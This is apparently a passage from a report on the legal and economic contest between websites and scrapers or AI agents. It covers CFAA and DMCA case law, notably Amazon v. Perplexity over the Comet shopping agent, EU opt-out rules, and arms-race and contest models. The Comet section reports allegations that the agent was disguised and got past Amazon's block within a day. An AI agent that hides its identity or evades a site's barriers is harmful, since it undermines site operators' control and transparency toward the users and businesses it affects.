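Site owners have also used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a police database in return for money had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for using it did not matter. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, concludes that the CFAA gives the most protection to data behind a technical "gate", such as a login.

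LinkedIn's public profiles had no such gate. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that copying them was probably not unauthorized access. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

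In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court decided that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, which sells scraped data, from collecting public pages while logged out. A site's terms are therefore easier to enforce against visitors who use an account.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's shop. Perplexity declined to send the line of identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

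Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, after first trying to block Comet with software. The complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a barrier on 19 August to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of hiding the agent and putting customers' data at risk. It also complained that Comet did not offer customers the option of adding products to an existing delivery.

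On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces her reasoning to *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit let a platform revoke another company's access even though the platform's users had agreed to it. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy the data those agents had collected, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it before its start date of 17 March.

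On 4 August, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel cancelled the injunction. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, and the case continues in the trial court.

### Who "accesses" a site through an agent?

To win under the CFAA, Amazon first had to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the panel's account of how Comet works. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

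The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person, which in law includes a company. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person," they wrote. The assistant itself therefore could not break the law. Perplexity could, but the judges took access to mean entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's. They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help.

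*Power Ventures* did not change the judges' minds. In that case, the company had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and the court had assumed, with little analysis, that this counted as access. The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which involved a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to a user's computer. Comet is more active than that extension, but its maker's servers also had no direct contact with the site.

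The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason as its federal claim. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

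This is a reasonable reading of "access", but it makes the legal outcome depend heavily on where the software runs. Ropes & Gray warns that a court may decide differently if an agent contacts a site directly from its maker's servers, as many personal agents do. Amazon would receive the same order for the same shoes, but the agent's maker would face a greater legal risk. Developers could reduce that risk by moving their agents onto users' machines. The tests by Fayolle and colleagues suggest that this would also make the agents harder for sites to detect.

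The answer is uncertain even for agents on a company's servers. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman recalls a copyright case about Cablevision, whose customers could record television on the company's machines. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. But in 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, even though, as Goldman understands it, ticket brokers operated RMG's software themselves. Goldman suggests that courts might reconcile such cases by asking how much the software's provider helps, though he expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

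### What the ruling leaves open

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on two claims, based on the evidence available at an early stage, and stressed that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". HaystackID, a legal data company, notes that the judges did not consider a separate fraud provision in the CFAA or decide whether Amazon could sue under contract or tort law. They also did not need to decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the site has refused, because they found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers.

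The court's view of the facts may also change. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon alleges that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon directly, contrary to what the company had told the judges. If the trial court finds that they did, the main reason for the August ruling would no longer apply.

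The ruling lifted an order against Perplexity, but it does not require Amazon to admit Perplexity's agent or anyone else's. The court confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September. A site generally doesn't need a statute to refuse a visitor, although Rijo's subtitle refers to agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". Competition law is also unlikely to help the agents' makers. Pattison and colleagues point to *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), in which the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their rivals.

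Amazon's terms bind its customers, so the company could close the account of someone who uses a forbidden agent, or perhaps sue them. Goldman sees a problem whether or not courts enforce such bans. If courts enforce every ban, people could face legal trouble for visiting a site without first checking its terms. If they don't, Amazon's clear refusal has little legal force.

### Is getting past a barrier a copyright violation?

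Some sites have turned to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law from 1998. Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act. If every page counted as a separate act, a scraper that took a million pages could owe at least $200 million, far more than it would cost to solve a site's puzzles.

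In October 2025, Reddit sued three scraping companies and Perplexity under this law. It alleged that the scrapers had got past Google's defences to collect Reddit posts from search results. In December, Google sued one of those scrapers, SerpApi, over the scraping of Google's search results. Both Reddit and Google argue that a system that blocks bots counts as a control on access to copyrighted material.

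It is unclear whether such a system counts as an access control under Section 1201. Anyone can open Google's search results without an account, so a defendant can argue that the system controls how people fetch the page rather than whether they may read it. Google also doesn't own most of the text in its results, and Reddit's users keep the copyright in what they post. The companies can answer that Section 1201 protects access controls no matter who owns the work, and that a system can control access by programs even if it lets people in freely. If courts accept this argument, makers of delegated agents could be at legal risk as well as bulk scrapers, because agents also encounter CAPTCHAs.

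A written request to stay out does not count as an access control under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had violated Section 1201 by ignoring robots.txt, a file that lists a site's rules for crawlers but does not block them.

### Opting out in the European Union

In the European Union, a written refusal can have legal force even without a technical barrier. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means analysing large amounts of material by computer. The owner can reserve this right, and for online material the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations that mine data for science may ignore such a reservation.

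Courts are still deciding what counts as machine-readable. In a dispute over a photograph in an AI training dataset, a Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that a ban written in ordinary English might qualify, because software can now interpret it. But in December 2025 the appeals court found that such a ban had not been machine-readable in 2021, when the copying took place.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable signals, and not to bypass technical barriers such as paywalls. Meta declined to sign, but under the Act it must still have such a policy.

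This gives robots.txt some of the force it lacks in the United States, but mostly for copying for AI training. It has little to do with an agent that buys shoes. European rules on personal data also discourage scraping, as Pattison and colleagues note. Even a public profile can contain personal data.

### A proposal for delegated agents

Pattison and colleagues think that lawmakers should stop applying rules for scrapers to agents that act for one user. They propose three principles:

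- **Delegation.** There should be a strong presumption against blocking an authorised agent from a service that its user may use.
- **Transparency.** Sites should disclose which agents they block and why. Agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. Where a person could visit anonymously, the agent need only show that someone has authorised it.
- **Proportional restriction.** A restriction should address a concrete risk, be the mildest one that works, and do more good than harm. Server load, fraud and other people's privacy can justify restrictions, but protecting a site's competitive position cannot.

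Amazon's letter to Perplexity shows how these principles might apply. Perplexity failed the transparency test if, as Amazon alleges, it deliberately hid the agent. Risks to customers' passwords could justify a restriction, though perhaps not a complete ban if a safer way to connect would remove them. The missing delivery option would justify very little, because customers can decide whether Comet's convenience is worth losing that option.

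One difficulty is that services often forbid customers to share a login with a friend. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend might otherwise have paid, whereas an AI agent would never have been a customer. That is true, but the agent's maker still benefits. According to eWeek, Perplexity told the trial court that it could lose users, market share and its "first-mover advantage" under an injunction. A site could reasonably object to another company building a business on its service without an agreement.

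Site operators also argue that they own their servers and may decide who uses them. Pattison and colleagues answer that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how a person receives a page. The comparison is persuasive for an agent that only reads, but weaker for one that spends money or changes an account, because a mistake can leave the site with a refund or dispute to handle.

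The objection that agents cost publishers money is harder to answer. Platforms told the researchers that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. The principles would let sites restrict agents because of the cost of serving that traffic, but lost advertising might not justify blocking them. Pattison and colleagues suggest replacing advertising income with payments and licences, but admit that they have no complete economic plan. Large publishers can negotiate licences, but a small site could lose its advertising income well before such payments amount to much.

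Sites may also fear that training crawlers will pose as personal agents. By Cloudflare's figures, training crawlers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as user-directed agents in 2025. Pattison and colleagues would treat an agent that secretly collects training data as exceeding its user's authority, and would let sites block agents that don't identify themselves. But sites can't check for themselves whether an agent is secretly collecting training data, so the rule would need audits or penalties to work.

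They suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could treat secret blocking as deceptive if a site implies that its customers have unrestricted access. They prefer new legislation for the broader changes, starting with transparency.

The paper's account of *Amazon v. Perplexity* is now out of date. The paper, dated July 2026, treats the March injunction as a sign that an agent would need permission from both the user and the platform. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction 19 days after the paper's date. The court did not decide whether an agent needs both permissions, but the injunction can no longer serve as authority for that requirement.

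### Does the law reduce technical blocking?

A lawsuit can end a dispute with one known company, as it did with hiQ, but it does much less against scrapers whose operators a site cannot identify. Courts are also slow compared with software. Amazon says Perplexity got past the August 2025 barrier within a day, while the Ninth Circuit did not rule on a temporary order until nine months after the suit began.

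Amazon blocked Muse about seven weeks after losing in court, but the loss may not have prompted the block, because Amazon was already blocking agents before any judge had ruled. In August 2025, it updated its robots.txt to restrict AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. It put up its barrier against Comet the same month. Muse did not launch until September 2026, so Amazon could not have blocked it sooner. Because the March injunction never took effect, nobody could observe whether a legal ban would have led Amazon to relax its technical defences.

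US law probably encourages technical blocking more than it replaces it, though the law's effects are less clear than its incentives. Ropes & Gray advises businesses to strengthen both their terms and their technical protections, including bot detection and rate limits. Under the CFAA, a site has a stronger claim if it requires a login than if its pages are open. If Google and Reddit's argument succeeds, the owner of a system that blocks bots could also sue anyone who gets past it. Sites therefore have a legal reason to build barriers as well as a practical one.

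The European opt-out could have the opposite effect on training crawlers, because a site can refuse them without building anything. That depends on whether the crawlers obey the opt-out. A site owner who finds one of their articles in a model's output often cannot tell whether it came from the AI company's own crawler, a hired scraper, or someone else who had copied the page.

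## When does an arms race level off, and when does it keep growing?

Scrapers have adapted to most of the defences described so far, and sites have then changed their defences again. Such an exchange can die down, with each step smaller than the last, or it can escalate. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, tried to work out which happens between rival countries. His equations are not specific to weapons, so they can describe any two sides that react to each other.

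### Richardson's model

Let x be the effort that a site puts into its defences and y the effort that a scraper's operator puts into getting past them, each measured in thousands of dollars a month. (The letters are new here, so k no longer means the cost that a defence adds.) Richardson's equations for how fast the two change are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The site raises its effort in proportion to the scraper's effort (ky) and lowers it in proportion to its own current effort (ax). The constant g, which Richardson called a grievance, covers any reason for building defences that doesn't depend on this scraper's effort. The scraper's equation has the same three parts.

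Suppose the operator raises y by one unit and keeps it there. The site's effort climbs until the growing restraint cancels the reaction, which happens after k/a units. The operator answers each of those with l/b units. If k/a times l/b is less than one, each round of replies is smaller than the one before, and the race settles. The condition for a stable equilibrium is therefore:

ab > kl

The table shows three races in which a and b are 0.5, g and h are 1, and both sides start from nothing.

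| Reaction (k and l) | Equilibrium for each side | Effort after 10 months | Effort after 50 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 7.9 | 18.4 |
| 0.6 | none | 17.2 | 1,474 |

Increasing the strength of the reaction by half, from 0.3 to 0.45, quadruples the level at which the race settles. The race also takes longer to settle, so both sides are still increasing their effort after four years. Someone who watched only the first ten months could easily mistake this race for one without a limit.

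Richardson tested the model on the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. If the two alliances reacted equally strongly, the yearly increase should lie on a straight line when plotted against the total. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, the yearly increase grew from £5.6 million to £50.3 million, and the points fitted a line closely. Its upward slope meant that reaction outweighed restraint. But Richardson had only four points. Smith (2020) also reports in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that later studies found limited evidence of stable equations of this kind.

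Richardson also considered a version in which each side reacts to the gap between the two efforts instead of the rival's total. That version always levels off, and with the numbers in the table, each side settles at 2, however strong the reaction. Richardson thought it inadequate by itself, because arms races do occur. A website owner who buys better detection only when scrapers get through is reacting to the gap, while one who upgrades whenever a supplier reports more attacks worldwide is reacting to the total and can keep upgrading even when already ahead.

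### What automation might do to the numbers

Faster software doesn't by itself make a race unstable. If every rate in the equations doubles, the race runs twice as fast and settles at the same level. But a race can become unstable if automation speeds up reactions more than restraint.

Automation probably makes the race more likely to keep growing. Detection systems that retrain continuously raise k, the strength of the defender's response, and developers who can revise an agent within a day, as Amazon says Perplexity did, raise l, the strength of the scraper's. Restraint still works largely through budgets and staff reviews, which happen monthly or yearly. Defences that are free to switch on lower a, the defender's restraint. The effect on b, the scraper's restraint, is less clear, because an operator who pays a language model to read every page notices the bill sooner than one who runs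 a simple script, which would raise b. Demand for training text has given operators a stronger standing reason to scrape (h), and suppliers that block by default have raised g, the standing reason to defend, for sites that may never have had a scraper.

These are guesses about direction, and they depend on what the letters mean. Smith lists three readings of a: fatigue from spending, the speed at which a side moves towards its desired level, and bureaucratic inertia. Cheaper, faster software would lower a under the first reading but raise it under the second.

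Richardson said the equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". That description may fit automated systems better than it fit governments. But somebody pays for those systems, and the equations don't include the value of the data, even when effort reaches 1,474 in the third race in the table.

### What a contest costs when the prize is limited

The economist Gordon Tullock started from the prize. In his model, each side chooses how much effort to make, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Let V be the value of the prize, and let the two sides make efforts G₁ and G₂ at unit costs c₁ and c₂. The first side's expected profit is:

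V × G₁/(G₁ + G₂) − c₁G₁

The first side adds effort until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by only c₁, its cost per unit, and the second side does the same with its own unit cost, c₂. Solving the two conditions together gives the first side a c₂/(c₁ + c₂) chance of winning. Each side spends V × c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)², where V is the value of the prize, so both spend the same amount even when their unit costs differ.

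| First side's unit cost, compared with its rival's | Its chance of winning | Spending by each side, as a share of the prize | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Half | 67% | 22% | 44% |
| A quarter | 80% | 16% | 32% |
| A tenth | 91% | 8% | 17% |

The two sides waste the most when they are evenly matched. As the gap in costs widens, the weaker side cuts back because extra effort is rarely worth the expense, and the stronger side then doesn't need to spend as much either. When one side's costs are a quarter of the other's, it keeps 64% of the prize's value after expenses, and its rival keeps 4%.

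The share of the prize that each side spends depends only on the ratio of their costs. If AI cut both sides' unit costs by 90%, each would still spend a quarter of the prize, but that money would buy ten times as much effort. Cheaper tools therefore reduce total spending only if they cut one side's costs more than the other's.

More contestants usually mean more waste. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives a formula by which ten equal contestants together spend 90% of the prize's value competing for it. But some contestants may stay out. If two contestants each have a cost of 1 per unit of effort, a third whose cost is 2 or more does best by making no effort.

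This model fits web data imperfectly, because ten scrapers can all copy the same price list without using it up. Leppala studies contests that several participants can win and notes that standard models tend to predict more waste than direct measurements find. The percentages in the table are better read as a ranking than as a forecast of spending.

### Unequal stakes

The two sides may also value the prize differently. If their costs are equal but the prize is worth four times as much to one of them, that side spends four times as much and wins 80% of the time. A site with inefficient defences can therefore hold out against a more efficient scraper if the prize is worth enough to the site.

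Biologists had reached a similar idea by different reasoning. In 1979, Dawkins and Krebs called it the "life-dinner principle" in *Arms races between and within species*. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal and can still have cubs. Natural selection therefore acts more strongly on the rabbit's speed than on the fox's. Sometimes the attacker has more at stake. As Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* explains, a parasite usually dies if its host defeats it, while a defeated host is usually only weakened.

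On the web, which side's survival is at stake varies from case to case. A company that sells scraped prices can't operate without access, while the shop it scrapes may lose only a small part of its margin. A small publisher may depend on visitors for its whole income, while an AI company that can't get the publisher's articles can train on other text. Bot blocking is a minor expense for a shop, but the specialist firm that sells it depends on it working, so the shop's defences may be much better than its own stake would justify.

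An important difference from biology is that a company can change its software within a day because it expects to lose money, before the loss happens. Foxes and rabbits improve over generations, as the worst of them leave fewer descendants.

### Replying to a defence that is already in place

In Tullock's model the two sides choose at the same time, but a website has to put its defence in place first, and a scraper's operator can then see which requests succeed. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues studied this order of moves in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), using spam filters. They included online shopping as another such contest, because merchants were already changing their sites to stop price-comparison programs from reading them.

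The researchers took 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list and trained a simple filter that treated each word as evidence. It missed 94 of the spam messages. Next, a program with complete information about the filter disguised the spam by adding up to 20 words to each message, and the filter missed all 481. When the researchers rebuilt the filter to account for this disguise, it missed only 93 and wrongly flagged no legitimate mail.

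The side that moves last has a large advantage, at least when it knows its opponent as well as these programs did. In practice, an operator has to infer a site's rules from its responses, and the site can only guess how much the operator will spend on disguise.

Dalvi and colleagues then ran the two programs for many more rounds, and the programs never reached an equilibrium. Words that had made spam look innocent became suspicious once the filter learned from the disguised messages. The spam program dropped those words, the filter stopped associating them with spam, and they became useful as a disguise again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

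A defender can take away part of the second mover's advantage by being unpredictable. Suppose a scraper can take either 50 or 100 pages a day, each worth one cent to its operator. If the site catches it, the operator keeps that day's pages but loses 80 cents' worth of future access. With a fixed limit of 100, the scraper takes 100. If the site instead applies a limit of 50 on seven days out of ten, chosen at random, taking 100 pages brings in an average of:

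100 − 0.7 × 80 = 44 cents

The operator does better by taking 50 pages and never getting caught. The site therefore benefits from the stricter limit every day but inconveniences its busiest legitimate visitors on only 70% of days. Knowing the odds doesn't help the operator, as long as the scraper can't detect which limit applies on a given day.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, proved a more general result for a defender who also takes false alarms into account. In their model, the defender has to randomise its limit at equilibrium, because the attacker would stay just inside any fixed limit and so give the defender a reason to move it. The attacker copies ordinary users, but only in the patterns of behaviour it gains the most from.

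Randomising works only if getting caught is expensive. If getting caught cost the operator in the example less than 50 cents, even a permanent limit of 50 pages would not stop the scraper from taking 100. An operator who can return under a new address may lose almost nothing. Randomising also makes mistakes harder to trace, since a person may get through on Monday and fail on Tuesday without having done anything differently.

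### Four possible outcomes

In **a costly equilibrium**, the site keeps paying for defences and the operator keeps paying to get past them. This is the usual result in Tullock's model and the stable result in Richardson's. It requires each reply to be smaller than the last and the prize to remain worth pursuing for both sides.

**Cycling** occurs when no single method works best against every method the other side might use, and returning to an old method is easy. It is more likely if each side learns mainly from the latest round, as the spam filter did. A site could reduce cycling by continuing to test for old disguises, though those tests would take resources.

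**One side leaving** is impossible between two contestants in Tullock's model, because if a rival makes no effort, even a tiny effort wins the whole prize. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) shows that one side can leave if success depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. In his example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but still gets about 7% of the prize. Leaving in this model therefore requires very unequal stakes and something to fall back on. For example, an operator who stops trying to enter a shop may still find some of its prices in search results. An operator will also leave if access costs more than it is worth, even with nothing to fall back on.

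**Agreed rules** must leave both sides better off than fighting would. Two equal sides in Tullock's contest each keep a quarter of the prize after expenses, so an even split without fighting would double what they have. When one side's costs are a quarter of the other's, it keeps 64% of the prize by fighting and would refuse an even split. A deal is still possible because fighting wastes 32% of the prize, but the weaker side has to accept the smaller share.

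Each side would also be tempted to cheat. Suppose two equal sides repeat the contest every month and have agreed to split the prize without fighting. If one secretly makes a small effort, it takes the whole prize once, gaining an extra half. If its rival finds out and the contest resumes, the cheat is worse off each month by a quarter of the prize than under the agreement, so its losses cancel the gain after about two months. The agreement can hold if both sides expect to deal with each other for longer than that and can recognise a breach. A site can hold a named company to such terms, but not an operator who keeps changing identity.

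The timing of a deal also matters. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) reviews contests in which the winner can sell the prize to the loser afterwards. The sale gives the prize to whoever values it most, but expecting a sale can make both sides fight harder beforehand. Similarly, a licence negotiated after years of blocking and evasion may lead the next publisher and the next AI company to fight harder before they reach a deal.

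Restraint can also last without a formal agreement. In Hirshleifer's model, two equal sides make no effort if the prize is small enough, because a little extra effort would win less than it uses up. This might explain why most scrapers obeyed robots.txt until about 2024, when text had become much more valuable for training AI. Dawkins and Krebs give the example of flowers and bees, which may have evolved to a point that suits both. For many years, websites and search crawlers had a similar relationship.

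### What the models leave out

All the models above hold their parameters fixed while the contest runs. Smith describes how military spending in India and Pakistan seemed to follow a steady pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, which broke down at about the time both countries went nuclear. A new kind of AI model could change the cost of scraping as abruptly, and an equilibrium calculated from last year's costs would then be of little use. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) criticize such models in biology more broadly. When the models allow more strategies and imperfect knowledge, the equilibrium often disappears, and a contest may spend much of its time away from any stable point.

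Most of the models also have only two players. In Richardson's first example, two sides with a reaction of 0.3 and a restraint of 0.5 settle at 5 each. If a third side joins and all three react to one another, each faces a combined reaction of 0.6, which exceeds its restraint, so the race has no stable equilibrium even though any two of them alone would settle. The web has thousands of sites and scrapers, but they don't all react to one another, so adding players doesn't necessarily have this effect. A large blocking company links many of these contests, since a scraper's change at one site can alter the defences at all the other sites the company protects.

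The models mostly leave out people outside the contest. Richardson and Tullock count only what the two sides spend. Dritsoula and colleagues include false alarms, but only as a loss to the defender. When a blind reader fails a check and leaves, the site loses one visit, but the reader may lose far more. The models also leave out any supplier that earns more when both sides increase their effort.

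### How to tell the outcomes apart

Rising traffic or spending alone isn't enough to predict whether an arms race will level off, since the second race in Richardson's table also grows for years before it does. Several measurements together would be more informative.

| Outcome | Spending | Unwanted requests that succeed | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | Yearly increases get larger | Could rise or fall | New ones keep appearing |
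| Costly equilibrium | Steady | Steady share | Change little |
| Cycling | Moves up and down | Share rises and falls repeatedly | Old ones return |
| One side leaves | Falls on both sides | Almost none, or almost all | One side stops adapting |
| Agreed rules | Falls while permitted traffic continues | Few attempts | More agents identify themselves or pay |

Richardson's test could be useful here. A race is levelling off if yearly increases in combined spending shrink as the total rises. Companies on both sides mostly keep their spending private, but some prices are public. The fee for paid CAPTCHA solving doesn't seem to have risen since 2010, which is evidence against a runaway race over CAPTCHAs, though operators may have moved their effort elsewhere.

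A fall in detected attacks, like the one hCaptcha reports, could mean that scrapers have left or that they are avoiding detection. The market for scraped data can help show which. If fresh copies of a shop's prices are still on sale a month after detected attacks stop, someone is still collecting them.

Growth on both sides also doesn't prove that they are reacting to each other. Smith notes that two countries may arm for domestic reasons or in response to a third, and the figures would look the same as if they were arming against each other. Sites may buy more protection because it comes bundled with their hosting, while scrapers multiply because AI companies want more text. A supplier that protects thousands of similar sites could test this by introducing a new defence at a random half of them. If scrapers changed their methods only at those sites, they would be responding to the defence.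 If they changed everywhere at once, the cause could be a general software upgrade, or scraper operators might have learned about the defence at one site and prepared for it at the rest.

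## How did earlier contests between automated systems turn out?

Programs worked against other programs in email spam, high-speed trading, Wikipedia maintenance and ticket sales years before AI agents began visiting websites. None of these contests exactly matches the one over web access, but each has lasted long enough for us to see whether anything stopped the escalation.

### Email spam

Storm was a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated it and changed the links in some of its messages so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy website. They tracked the results for 26 days.

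| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The campaign produced 28 orders, or one for every 12.4 million messages. Those orders would have brought in $2,732, slightly less per message than the $0.00001 that Motoyama and colleagues later used in their CAPTCHA study. The researchers' machines relayed instructions to only about 1.5% of the Storm network, and from this the researchers estimated that the whole network could earn about $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam. They warned that 28 sales from one campaign were a weak basis for any wider claim.

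Spam filters were already very good, letting about 7 in every 100,000 test messages reach the inbox at Gmail and none at Hotmail. But a filter protects only the inboxes behind it, and Storm's operators could make up for blocked messages by sending more from other people's computers. At the going rate of nearly $80 per million messages, the pharmacy campaign would have cost a paying customer more than $25,000, so Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators ran it themselves. Filtering may have driven out smaller spammers, but the most efficient ones stayed in business.

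In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a part of the spam business that spammers could not easily replace. They collected nearly a billion spam links between August and October 2010 and placed more than 100 orders with the shops behind them. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a spammer could easily switch companies and buy a new domain for under a dollar. Banks were much harder to replace. The 76 orders that revealed payment details went through only 13 banks, and three banks handled payment for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. A shop that lost its bank needed days or weeks to open a new account, and few banks would take such a customer.

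Brand owners soon began buying counterfeit products to identify the banks that collected the money. They then complained to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine a bank if it kept serving the seller. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 of the businesses that ran such shops and paid spammers a commission. All but a handful of the accounts named in complaints went out of use within 30 days.

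Most sellers switched banks instead of closing. When an account that had drawn a complaint went out of use, the next purchase went through a different bank 69% of the time, compared with 45% for accounts without complaints. The share of sellers with no further successful purchases was similar, at 21% with a complaint and 18% without. But switching was expensive, because banks held back part of a seller's revenue to cover future refunds, in many cases more than $1 million, and the seller was likely to forfeit it.

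Sellers of pirated software fared much worse. One software company pursued all of them, following each one to its next bank, and many closed in November 2011. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security (2012) that the campaign initially "shut down the entire business for everyone". A couple of sellers survived by dropping that company's products.

The pharmacies held out longer, partly by screening out investigators who posed as customers. One began asking new customers for photo identification, and a marketer then complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Like a CAPTCHA on a website, the screening also drove away genuine customers.

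Pressure on banks worked better than spam filtering because it affected all of a seller's income at once. To achieve the same effect, thousands of email providers would have had to filter well, and spammers could still make money through the ones that didn't. Pressure on a shared supplier, such as a bank, works only if there are few alternatives and switching takes time.

Bulk scrapers rarely depend on such a supplier. They can invoice the companies that use their data instead of taking card payments from the public, and they can rent new servers within minutes. The card networks also had firm grounds to act because the goods were counterfeit or otherwise illegal, whereas copying public web pages is often legal.

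### Trading in milliseconds

High-frequency trading firms use software to buy and sell within fractions of a second. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim compared a futures contract traded in Chicago with a fund traded in New York that follows the same index of US shares. When the price of one moved, the price of the other was briefly out of date, and the fastest firm could profit from the difference.

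In high-frequency trading, the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 by 2011, but the typical profit per unit traded barely changed. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the research, describes the prize as looking like a "constant". A firm wins by being faster than its rivals, so when they all get faster, the prize stays the same and each has paid for new equipment. In 2010, one company completed a cable between Chicago and the New York area at a cost of about $300 million. It cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links overtook it within a few years.

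Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill later measured these races directly, using 43 days of message records from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The records included failed attempts, so the researchers could count losers as well as winners. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of trading in the largest shares. The average race was worth only about £2, but the researchers estimated that such races were worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. That estimate covers the winnings, which other investors ultimately pay, but not everything firms spend on speed.

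Budish and colleagues proposed removing the reward for speed by changing how exchanges match orders. Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. Under the proposal, an exchange would collect orders for a short interval and then match them all at a single price. They suggested intervals of one second in the draft and a tenth of a second in the published version.

Suppose one firm is 100 microseconds faster than another. In a continuous market, it wins every race between them. If auctions take place every tenth of a second, its speed matters only when news arrives in the last 100 microseconds before an auction, which is 0.1% of the time. Otherwise, both firms' orders arrive in time and the firm offering the better price wins.

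The main stock markets still use continuous trading, and Taiwan's exchange switched to it in 2020 after years of holding auctions every few seconds. Exchanges have little reason to end the race for speed between trading firms, because they sell those firms fast connections and data.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. According to a joint report by US regulators, a fund company had started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and began trading them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The extra volume made the program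 sell faster, even though it didn't come from more real buyers.

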